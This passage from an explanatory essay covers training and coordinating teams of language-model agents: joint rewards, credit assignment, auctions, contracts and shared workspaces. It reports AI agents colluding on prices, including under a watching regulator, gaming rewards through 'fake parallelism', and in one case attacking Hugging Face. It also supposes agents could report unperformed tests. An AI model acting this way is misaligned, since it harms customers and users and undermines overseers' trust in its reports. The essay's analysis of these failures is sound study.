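The method then adjusts each agent's model to make what that agent wrote in attempt $k$ more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. MAGRPO gives all the agents the same number and doesn't estimate how much each one contributed.

In the coding tests, one small model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without exchanging messages. The reward required the right functions to be present and the code to be valid, then added points for each test passed and a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. On problems chosen because they can be split, the trained pair passed 75.0% of tests when given a second turn with error messages. The same pair passed 40.1% without training. A single model of about their combined size passed 63.4% without training and 66.7% with it.

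The second turn accounts for part of that lead. With only one turn, the trained pair passed 71.2%, still ahead of the single model's 66.7%. Liu and colleagues saw no significant improvement over a single model on the original set of problems, many of which are too small to split between two models.

The agents had two assigned roles but no other instructions on how to divide the work, and they developed several arrangements. Sometimes the main agent gave the helper a subtask. More often it wrote a backup in case the helper's code failed, or just added finishing touches to that code. A backup can make the helper as redundant as the third tester on module A, yet a joint reward credits both agents equally.

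The follow-up, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, presented at the ICML conference, improves how credit is spread over time. During training, another model called a *critic* reads every agent's history, $h_t$, and predicts the reward still to come, $V(h_t)$. After each turn the method computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

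where $r_t$ is the joint reward for that turn and $\gamma$ is again the weight on later rewards. If the team's prospects have improved, $\delta_t$ is positive, and the method reinforces what every agent wrote in that turn. This version is called CoLLM-CC. In another version, CoLLM-DC, each agent has its own critic that sees only that agent's history. Neither needs its critics once training is over, so the agents can then run separately.

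The researchers tested both on writing, coding and building in the game Minecraft, where they scored how closely a structure matched its specification.

| Method | Summaries, score (%) | Coding, pass rate (%) | Building letters, match (%) | Building a house, match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in parallel, untrained | 22.7 | 50.0 | 5.9 | 46.1 |
| One larger model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 36.6 | 43.2 |
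| One larger model, trained with a critic | 94.7 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| Two agents, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Two agents, CoLLM-DC | 95.4 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Two agents, CoLLM-CC | 95.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

The single trained model did practically as well as the pairs on the summaries, so most of the improvement there came from training on the reward rather than teamwork. The pairs were faster, taking about two seconds per answer compared with four. In coding and building, the pairs had two or four turns with feedback while the single models had one, so extra attempts may explain some of the pairs' lead. The single trained model still did better than the pairs at building the house.

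MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC ended up about level on coding, but CoLLM-CC settled after about 2,000 training steps and MAGRPO after about 5,000. MAGRPO has to sample $K$ alternatives at each turn, then $K$ more after each of those. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, that takes

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

calls to the models. For two agents and four alternatives, this is 40 calls for a task of two turns and 680 for a task of four. For the Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues therefore cut the alternatives to two, which gives noisier estimates. The separate critics in CoLLM-DC had a different problem. Each one tried to predict the team's future from one agent's history while the other agent kept changing, and on the longer tasks they never settled.

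In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call the alternative, designing a reward by hand for each agent or role, complex and onerous. They also object that agents trained on separate rewards may settle into an equilibrium that isn't the best one for the group. This can also happen with a joint reward, as the example of module C shows.

All of these teams had just two agents. Tumer and Wolpert write in *A Survey of Collectives* that giving every agent the full team reward works well in small groups but does not scale to hundreds or thousands of agents. The MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC experiments did not test this limit, so their results are compatible with it.

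### Finding out who earned the reward

For a pair of coders, a difference reward would often change nothing. If the main function depends on the helper, removing either function breaks the program, so $G(z_{-i})$ is zero and $D_i$ equals $G$. Separate credit matters more in larger teams, where some members could drop out without affecting the result.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* notes that rewards also tend to arrive at the end of a long task, when it is hard to tell which messages or decisions led to success. It therefore adds two predictions to each agent's training at every turn, one about the hidden state of the task and one about what its partner will do. After the run, the training program scores these predictions against what happened. This gives each agent some feedback of its own for every turn, but the advantage used to adjust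 its behaviour is still the same for the whole team.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups responses by agent and turn, so that it compares a planner's first message only with other first messages by the planner. Accuracy on planning tasks rose from 14–47% with a single agent to 96.0–99.5%. The gains were smaller on coding (about 4–8%) and mathematics (about 9–18%). The planning tasks include puzzles such as Sudoku, where a program can check every answer, so they are close to the best case for learning from a reward. A related problem is that one agent's scores may vary much more than another's. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes work which found that the standard single-agent method becomes unstable with several agents, and that scaling the advantages separately for each agent makes training stable again.

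The same survey lists a method that divides credit by the *Shapley value*. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it raises the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. These shares always add up to $G$, which seems fair, but they can be bad incentives. In the three-tester example, when all three are on A, the agent that joins first adds 10 and the others add nothing, so each averages 3.33, the same equal share that kept them all on A. With two agents on A and one on B, difference rewards add up to only 2, even though $G$ is 12, but this doesn't matter in training, where nobody has to divide real money.

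A language model can also judge how much each agent contributed. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method in which the model reads a description of the task, a record of each agent's observations and actions, and the team's rewards, then gives each agent a numerical credit for every step. This avoids rerunning the task without each agent, but the credits depend on the model's estimate of what would have happened. If the model gives more credit to agents that write confidently, training on those credits will reinforce that style.

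### Training only the agent in charge

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, avoids much of this problem by training only one agent in the team. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator directs sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents run on a fixed version of the model. Training treats their actions as part of the orchestrator's environment, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide, a website on working with language models. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did well, but the method doesn't need that proof because it adjusts only the orchestrator.

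The orchestrator's reward has three parts: the quality of the final result, how much of the work ran in parallel, and how many subtasks the sub-agents completed. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* explains that without a reward for parallel work, an orchestrator may fall into "serial collapse", where it hands everything to one sub-agent. But an orchestrator rewarded for parallel work may invent pointless subtasks, which the company calls fake parallelism, so the reward also counts completed subtasks.

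In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, a reward for parallel work is not factored, because the orchestrator can increase it without improving the result and may make the result worse. The system needs this reward at first to get the orchestrator to try delegating, but shouldn't keep it permanently. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot gradually reduces the two additional parts of the reward to zero during training, so that the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

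The gain Moonshot reports is mainly in speed. In searches that need many sources, the swarm collected results up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent that fetched them one by one. Because the baseline is a single agent, we can't tell how much of the gain came from training rather than from running more agents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* states that the later K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, but these figures measure scale rather than quality.

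Moonshot's swarm is centralised, so it doesn't show that a reward can get decentralised agents to work towards a common goal. Its orchestrator is like a manager who assigns the three testers to modules and learns from $G$ alone. Because only the orchestrator learns, there is no other agent's reward to align. But the sub-agents never learn to work together, and if the orchestrator fails to pass on one of the user's limits, nothing in the training teaches them to ask about it.

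### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has gone further and sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises interviews in which Noam Brown, who leads the public discussion of this work, described the training. The models have tools for messaging each other, and the training encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

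Brown did not explain how OpenAI scores a group or divides the credit, and he gave no measurement of how much the training helps. He only estimated how much the number of agents mattered in one case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, in a few days. Brown said he wouldn't attribute even 10% of the success to the use of many agents, and attributed most of it to the strength of the underlying model. This is an informed opinion, because OpenAI didn't test whether 1,000 agents would have done almost as well, as such runs are too expensive. It also doesn't show how well training agents together works, since that could work very well even if the benefit of having many agents is small.

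### Where designed rewards run out

Every reward in this family is based on a $G$ that can be computed. Tumer and Wolpert regard a well-defined score for the whole system as essential, though the designer may have to construct it, for instance by adding up the agents' own utilities or by using the utility of the worst-off agent. These two choices would lead to different behaviour, and the method does not determine which is right.

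The formal model behind MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC divides the state of the world into a part that the system can read and a part that only the user knows, and the reward is computed only from the first. What the shoe shop owner meant when she ruled out customer data would belong to the second part. Unless she or the designer turned that meaning into a rule that a program can check, a team of agents could use data she meant to exclude and still receive the full reward.

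The reward for summaries illustrates the danger on a small scale. It combined the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the number of transition words, such as "however". None of these checks whether a summary is true to the original. Liu and colleagues present the measures as simple stand-ins for a better reward, which is reasonable in a test of a training method. But scores above 90% on them are evidence that two agents learned to write one short and one longer summary in a similar style, which is coherence in almost the literal sense. They are not evidence of fidelity. (Reward designs can also fail because the tests themselves contain mistakes, a problem for verifiers of every kind.)

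Even when $G$ is computable, the designer has to estimate what it would have been without each agent. In the module example, this takes simple arithmetic. For language-model agents, one option is to rerun the whole task without agent $i$, which means up to 300 additional runs for a swarm of 300. These runs may not help. The difference reward reduces noise because both of its terms contain the same actions by the other agents, but in a new run those agents will make different random choices, so the noise no longer cancels. If the two runs vary independently and by the same amount, their difference has twice the variance of $G$ alone, and the agent would learn more easily from the joint reward.

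The other option is to keep everyone else's work fixed, delete agent $i$'s part and compute the score again. This removes the noise but doesn't account for how the others would have adapted. If the venue agent in the conference example had never existed, another agent would probably have booked a hall, so deleting the booking makes the venue agent's contribution look far too large. The aristocrat utility is hard to compute here because it needs an average over everything the agent might have done. A language model's possible actions include every text it could write, so a designer can only sample a few.

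Separate ownership is a harder limit, because Wolpert and Tumer assumed that the designer sets every agent's reward. That assumption let them do without auctions and other ways of getting honest information out of agents. Bob can train his own coding agent, but he can't retrain Alice's, and she would have no reason to let him. When agents have different owners, a designer has to take their existing aims as given and can only change what they gain from their actions, for example through payments.

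Finally, agents trained to cooperate may cooperate toward the wrong goal. A joint reward makes agents better at raising the score they trained on, but some of the skills they learn, such as dividing up work and deferring to one another, are just as useful for other purposes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated well, but this did not keep them to a legitimate goal.

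Understanding AI raises a further worry that agents trained to collaborate might meet agents outside their team that persuade them to act against their own users. A reward that always favours cooperation gives them no practice in refusing. Designers could include unreliable or hostile agents in training and score the team on how well it serves its user when they are present. They would then need a $G$ that distinguishes helping a teammate from being misled by an outside agent, which is harder to compute than the share of tests a program passes.

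## Auctions and contracts as a substitute for a common objective

Bob can't retrain Alice's coding agent, but he could pay for its work. In *mechanism design*, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules of exchange under which agents that pursue their own aims still produce a good joint result. The agents don't need to know or care about the system objective $G$, but somebody has to decide what is worth paying for.

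### Announce, bid, award, report

The computer scientist Reid Smith published the *Contract Net* protocol in 1980. It hands out tasks in four steps:

1. *Announce*: an agent with a task to give away, the manager, broadcasts a description of it, the conditions for applying and a deadline.
2. *Bid*: agents that are free and suitable reply with an offer.
3. *Award*: the manager compares the offers and gives the task to one agent, the contractor.
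4. *Report*: the contractor does the work and sends back the result.

A contractor can become a manager by announcing parts of its own task. Each task has a manager, but the group has no permanent orchestrator, and nobody needs to know in advance which agent can do what.

The contractor knows only what the announcement contains. In the shoe shop, every announcement and subcontract would have to repeat the ban on customer data, so a limit can be left out, just as it can from a planner's instructions.

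Smith designed the protocol for cooperative agents, whose bids described their abilities rather than naming a price. Agents with separate owners may have reasons to exaggerate their abilities.

### A second-price auction for one task

Suppose Ana needs a program tested. Three agents with different owners could do it, and their costs are €3, €5 and €8. If Ana pays the lowest bidder what it asks for, the cheapest agent will try to ask for slightly less than €5, but it has to guess that figure. If it asks for €6, the job goes to the second agent, which spends €2 more to do the same work.

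In a *second-price auction*, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. If all three agents bid their true costs, the first agent wins, gets €5 and makes a profit of €2. The table shows what happens if one agent misstates its cost while the others are honest.

| Agent's cost (€) | Its bid (€) | Result | Its profit (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (honest) | Wins and gets 5 | 2 |
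| 3 | 1 | Wins and gets 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | Loses | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (honest) | Loses | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | Wins and gets 3 | −2 |
| 8 | 8 (honest) | Loses | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Wins and gets 3 | −5 |

An agent does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others bid. Let $c$ be that cost and $m$ the lowest bid among its rivals. If the agent wins, it earns $m - c$, which doesn't depend on its own bid. Its bid affects only whether it wins. Winning is profitable exactly when $m$ is greater than $c$, and an agent that bids $c$ wins in exactly those cases.

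The argument assumes that the agents act separately. Suppose the second agent agrees to bid €8 instead of €5. The first agent still wins, but the price rises to €8 and its profit rises from €2 to €5. It can pay the second agent part of the extra €3 as a reward. The second agent has no reason to break the agreement, because it could win only by bidding less than €3, and it would then lose money.

The cheapest agent still does the work, so the agents are as efficient as before, but Ana pays 60% more. She can limit the damage by setting a *reserve price*, the most she is willing to pay. With a reserve of €6, the agreement costs her at most one euro extra.

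Bids in an auction are also comparable only if they are for the same work. An analyst that reads the shoe shop's order histories despite the ban could probably finish sooner than one that does the work without them. Unless the announcement includes the ban and somebody checks that the winner obeyed it, the auction will tend to select the agent that breaks it.

### Charging agents for their effect on others

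The second-price auction is the simplest case of the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG), which also covers decisions that affect everybody at once. Each agent $i$ reports how much money every possible outcome $x$ is worth to it, $v_i(x)$. The mechanism chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total and charges each agent

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

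This is the amount by which agent $i$'s presence leaves the others worse off. An honest agent ends up with the total value minus the value the others could have had without it. This is the difference reward from the previous section, paid in money, so the agent does best when the mechanism maximises the true total.

Suppose the scores that Ana, Ben and Carla gave the three programming languages were amounts in thousands of euros.

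| Principal | Rust | Go | TypeScript | Payment if Go wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Go wins with a total value of €1,900. Without Ben, Rust would have won and been worth €1,500 to the other two. Go is worth €900 to them, so Ben pays the difference of €600. Carla doesn't change the result, so she pays nothing. If she claimed that TypeScript was worth €2,000 to her, it would win, but she would owe €1,700 for something worth €1,000 to her.

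Payments therefore remove the incentive to report dishonestly, which ordinary voting rules leave in place. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, stress that this guarantee covers only settings where people can value outcomes in money and pay. Payments also give richer principals more influence, since €1,000 matters less to a large company than to a student. The €800 has to leave the group, because if the three shared it out again, each could gain by changing the others' payments.

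### When a team divides what it produces

A team of contractors usually has only its joint fee to divide. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the fee will get full effort from everyone if nobody can see how hard the others work.

Let the team's output be worth $x(e_1, \dots, e_n)$, where $e_i$ is agent $i$'s effort, and let that effort cost the agent $c_i(e_i)$. A sharing rule gives each agent $s_i(x)$, and the shares always add up to $x$. For the team as a whole, agent $i$ should work until one more unit of effort adds as much value as it costs:

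$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

Left to itself, the agent compares the cost with its own share of the gain:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$ for every agent, which means that each agent receives the whole of each extra euro. This is impossible with two or more agents, because the shares add up to $x$ and the agents together can receive only one euro for each extra euro.

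Suppose two agents split a fee equally. An extra hour of checking would raise the fee by €10 and cost one agent's owner €6. The hour is worth working, but that owner would receive only €5, so the agent skips it.

Holmström proposes bringing in an outsider who can keep money the team forfeits. For example, a contract might pay the full fee if the output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each agent then loses its whole share by slacking. But somebody must know the efficient level, and whoever keeps the fee profits when the team just misses it.

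The result matters when agents with different owners divide real money. It doesn't apply when one owner trains all the agents, because every agent can then receive the full reward. Software agents have one advantage over people here, because their logs can show how many tests they ran, though not how carefully they thought about them.

### Agents that buy and sell unfinished work

In a long task, the early steps may be worth something only if the later ones succeed. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that agents sell one another the task in its current state. At every step, the agents bid for the right to work on it. The winner buys the task from the agent that worked on it last, changes it in some way and sells the result in the next auction. Its profit is

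$$U_i = r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k b^k_{s_{t+1}} - \max_{j \neq i} b^j_{s_t}.$$

The first term is any reward from the environment for the step. The second is the highest bid for the new state $s_{t+1}$, discounted by $\gamma$. The third is the second-highest bid for the old state $s_t$, which the winner pays.

Suppose a user pays 10 for a thorough report and 6 for a superficial one. Writing either costs 2. A writer will therefore pay up to 8 for a thorough analysis and up to 4 for a quick one. If the thorough analysis costs 3 and the quick one costs 1, the thorough analyst can offer 5 for the raw figures and the quick analyst only 3. The thorough analyst wins the figures, which is the better result overall. Neither analyst needs to know what the user pays, because the writers' bids reflect it.

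The society matches a single optimiser when every agent bids the total reward that would follow if it acted now and the others acted optimally afterwards. The highest bidder is then always the agent whose action is best for the whole. If a designer could tell the agents these totals, honest bidding would be best whatever the others did. In practice, the agents have to learn them from later bids, and for this case Chang and colleagues prove only that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium. (A more popular account of the work, *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020), calls it a dominant-strategy equilibrium, which is a stronger claim.)

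Auctions can also have bad equilibria. If the right to act is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, they can get stuck with bids of 100 and 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Chang and colleagues therefore give every agent a clone with the same abilities, so that an agent that bids too high or too low has a close competitor.

Clones also prevent bubbles. A seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so a buyer without close rivals could drive up prices without paying more. In a test where agents earned a reward by moving a marker along a row of six positions, societies without clones failed to find the best route. Even with clones, when sellers received more than buyers paid, the agent for stepping backwards outbid the one for stepping forwards.

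The society learned the route fastest when it had clones and matching payments. In a navigation task, it also adapted more quickly than a single learner when the goal moved. But these were small problems, and each bidder was a simple neural network that was trained on its own profits and could perform only one fixed operation.

The money in this economy comes from the environment's reward. The market is useful because it passes incentives from $G$ down to agents that never see $G$, but it doesn't create $G$. If the user can't say how much more a thorough report is worth than a superficial one, there is no basis for pricing an analysis.

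### Allocating work without prices

Two systems of language-model agents, AgentNet and Symphony, hand out work without an orchestrator and without prices.

In *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a list of numbers that represents its abilities. The system estimates the abilities a task requires and sends the task to the agent whose abilities match best. That agent can do the work, forward it or split it, and the connection between two agents grows stronger when work passed along it succeeds. The first assignment is less decentralised than the other steps because it compares all the agents at once.

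AgentNet receives the user's goal as the text of the task and as an evaluation function, $Eval$, which scores the answers, so it has a system objective. When an agent splits a task, it passes on its results but not its reasons for the split. Yang, Chai and colleagues say this stops mistakes in the reasoning from spreading, but it would also remove the kind of explanatory note that could have saved the shoe shop's report.

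*Symphony* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Contract Net. It sends the user's request to several planning agents, and each independently divides it into subtasks. A planner announces each subtask, the other agents reply with a score from 0 to 1 for how well they match it, and the agent with the highest score gets the work. A vote then decides between the final answers, with each answer weighted by the average match score of the agents that produced it.

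The user's goal enters the system only through the request, and each planner decides what background to pass on. An agent that overstates its abilities would get more work and more weight in the vote, without penalty. This is harmless when the agents all have the same owner, but when they have different owners, it is the problem that second-price auctions solve.

Both evaluations measured accuracy on questions with known answers. AgentNet came first or tied for first in eight of nine comparisons, sometimes narrowly. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved just one more of 140 mathematics problems than the next-best system. Its clearest win was 92% against 75% on 100 reasoning questions with Qwen-turbo.

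Symphony had its largest lead over AutoGen, a popular framework for agent teams, on reasoning questions with a small Mistral model, scoring 78% to AutoGen's 49%. Assigning the subtasks at random still gave 74%, so matching agents to tasks explains little of that lead. Wang and colleagues also state that Symphony beat every alternative on 83 competition maths problems, but in their results the Mistral model solved three of them with Symphony and five without it.

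None of these questions came with a budget, a ban or an unstated limit. The results are evidence that agents can find another suitable agent without an orchestrator, which is part of coherence, but they don't show whether agents follow a user's wishes.

### Whether language models bid honestly

An auction that rewards honest bidding works only if the bidders notice that honesty is rewarded. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models bid for an item in second-price auctions with three bidders. Each bidder had a private value between $0 and $49, and its best bid was exactly that value. They then ran the auction as a clock auction, in which the price rose and each bidder only had to decide at every price whether to stay in.

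| Model | Average error with sealed bids ($) | Average error with a rising clock ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four bid too little on average, and some sealed bids were off by $10 to $20. The clock helped because staying in is obviously safe as long as the price is below the item's value. Laying out the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the errors, but asking the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made them worse overall.

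Such mistakes probably matter less with newer models. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models bid close to their true values, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers.

An auction can also give the item to the right agent when agents bid poorly. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models, and in all 60 the item went to the bidder that valued it most. One model's winning bid matched its true value every time, but the other's did so only once. The second model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90, but the next bidder valued it at only 65, so these errors didn't change who won. If the next bidder had valued it at 85, a bid of 75 could have sent the item to the wrong agent.

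### Sellers that agree instead of competing

A more serious problem is that agents may stop competing in a market even when they understand it perfectly well. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers favour the cheapest. Sellers that keep undercutting one another drive the price down towards cost. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and was supposed to maximise its own profit.

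When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers in fierce competition would also end up at the same price, just above 10. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but doesn't report how high they were. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) supports this interpretation. In its experiments, pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid starting a price war. The same effect appeared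 in auctions.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in one market and found that mixing models from different companies did not in itself reduce collusion. A single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were.

Oversight seems more promising. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played both buyers and sellers. The sellers colluded more when they could talk and less when a regulator was watching. But when an authority figure pressed them for more profit, they colluded sooner and more heavily, and tended to put meeting that demand ahead of avoiding detection.

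The second-price auction has the same weakness, since the price rose from €5 to €8 when two agents cooperated. Cutting off private messages would make such a deal harder to arrange, but it may not be enough if the agents meet repeatedly and can see one another's bids.

### Whether a prompt binds an agent as money binds a firm

A firm that keeps selling below cost eventually closes, but an agent that does so usually loses nothing, because its "profit" is a number in a prompt. The agent pursues that number only to the extent that it was trained to follow instructions, and according to how it interprets this one. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing on auctions and contract theory to align agents, but warns that a model may not interpret an incentive written in ordinary language as the developer intended.

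The experiments support this. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how far prices rose, though a firm's costs and customers would be the same under either wording. Only one of the two Llama models bid honestly, although both faced the same rules and payoffs.

An agent can also follow an instruction too closely. A manager who wants higher profits may still hesitate to fix prices, because doing so is illegal in many countries and can lead to prison. An agent can't be imprisoned, and Anthropic observes that it also enters a market with no reputation to lose. Its owner can copy or repurpose it at will, so a bad reputation may be easy to shed.

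Designers can make the incentive more real by training agents on their profits, as Chang and colleagues did, so that a bad bid changes later behaviour. They can also have a program keep each agent's account and refuse the agent further work or computing time when the money runs out. This resembles bankruptcy, although it stops a careless agent only after it has spent the money. For agents with different owners, the more natural solution is a contract that makes each owner pay for failures, because the owner can lose money and so has a reason to choose a model that bids sensibly.

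### Who represents the user in the market

In Anthropic's pricing game, all the agents were sellers. They worked together smoothly, which would have cost customers money. A market among agents serves the user only if some participant acts for the user and can refuse a bad deal.

In the testing example, that participant is Ana or an agent buying for her. The buying agent writes the announcement, decides who may bid and sets the reserve price, so it needs to know what the work is worth to her and which limits apply. A mistake at this stage does as much harm as the shoe shop planner's narrow reading of "customer data", because every bidder works from the announcement. The buying agent also shouldn't share in the sellers' profits, because it could then gain from the agreement that raised Ana's price to €8.

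The buying agent must also decide whether to accept the finished work. Ana can see from a bid of €3 what an agent claims to need for testing her program, but not whether the agent tested it properly. If she pays for any report with the words "no faults found", the easiest way to earn the €5 is to write those words without running any tests.

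## Putting the goal into tests and a shared workspace

If Ana had tests she could run on the program herself, she would not have to take the agent's word for it. The tests can settle who gets paid, and if every agent can see which ones still fail, they also show what remains to be done. Each agent can then choose its own next job without a leader's instructions, though somebody still has to write the tests.

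### Termites, wasps and blackboards

Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) defines it as work that leaves a trace in the environment, which prompts further work by the same agent or others. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild their nests. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes the puzzle he faced, that every insect seems to work as if alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Grassé showed that the coordination comes mainly from the nest. An arrangement of building material triggers a termite to add to it, and the new arrangement triggers the next addition, by that termite or any other.

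Cues like these can also mislead. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and each finished stage is the cue for the next. In an experiment published in 1978, a researcher made a round hole in the neck of a half-built funnel. The hole gave the wasp the same cue as a nest entrance without a funnel. After inspecting the damage several times, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. It responded correctly to every cue, but none of the cues represented a finished nest.

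Computer scientists arrived at a similar arrangement in the 1970s with Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes independent specialist programs that never called one another. They wrote their guesses on a shared database, the *blackboard*, and each one ran when a guess it could use appeared there. For example, when one program posted likely syllables, another suggested words that contained them. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the system interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

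Hearsay-II still had some central control. Far more actions were possible at any moment than the computer could carry out, so a scheduler gave each one a priority and ran the action with the highest. The system also had an objective function, because it rated the credibility of every guess and looked for the most credible reading of the whole sentence.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts shared documents, code repositories and task queues as forms of stigmergy among language-model agents. Hearsay-II needed a specialist for each kind of guess, whereas a language model can work on almost any kind of trace. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) argues that this makes stigmergy practical for open-ended work, since a model can suggest improvements to a program or a meeting schedule from local signs of quality alone. But some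 faults have no local signs, as in the conference timetable described earlier, where every pair of events looked fine even though the order as a whole was circular.

Simultaneous changes are another weakness. *CodeCRDT* (2025) notes that older systems relied on locks or passed every change through one central point, while stigmergy didn't guarantee a consistent result. Two agents that edit the same function may leave a program that doesn't run, whereas a misplaced pellet of mud does little harm to a termite mound.

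### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), describes how he had 16 agents write one for the C language at Anthropic. The main goal was to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access, and each repeated the same cycle:

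1. A simple loop starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The prompt describes the problem and tells the agent to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect.
2. The agent reads the notes and progress files that earlier sessions left in the shared repository.
3. It claims a task by adding a small text file, a *lock*, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software Git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to choose something else.
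4. It works on the task in its own copy of the code.
5. It merges the other agents' changes into its copy, uploads the result and deletes the lock.

Carlini used no orchestrator, no other channel for messages and no process for managing high-level goals. Most agents took whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

The shared notes partly filled the role that mutual belief has in theories of teamwork. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches, so its successors could see what not to try after its session ended. The locks look less robust, because one agent accidentally shut down its own loop and Carlini doesn't describe any way to release a task claimed by an agent that has stopped running.

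### Tests as the system objective

The tests supplied what the agents' prompt did not, a way to measure progress. If $T_k(z)$ is 1 when the shared program passes test $k$ and 0 when it fails, the system objective is roughly

$$G(z) = \sum_k T_k(z).$$

An agent working on one failing test has a narrower local objective, which can conflict with $G$. If the agent fixes its own test but breaks three others, it has finished its job but lowered $G$ by two. Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features while adding new ones. Carlini responded by testing each change automatically and adding stricter rules to keep changes that broke existing code out of the shared version. This brought the local objectives closer to being factored, in the sense used above for rewards, because an agent could no longer complete its task at the expense of $G$.

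Agents could also waste hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and different agents got different samples. Sixteen independent samples of 10% cover about $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, of the tests.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He searched for good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The agents had no leader while they worked, but Carlini kept revising $G$. He also gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

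After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees, the team had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The table compares it with what he asked for. GCC is an established open-source compiler.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiles the Linux kernel | Builds a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor (x86, ARM and RISC-V) |
| Compatible with GCC | Passes 99% of most test suites and builds many large programs, but not all, so it can't simply replace GCC |
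| No dependencies | Needs only Rust's standard library for most work, but relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86; its own assembler and linker are still unreliable |
| Optimises the code it produces | Produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off |

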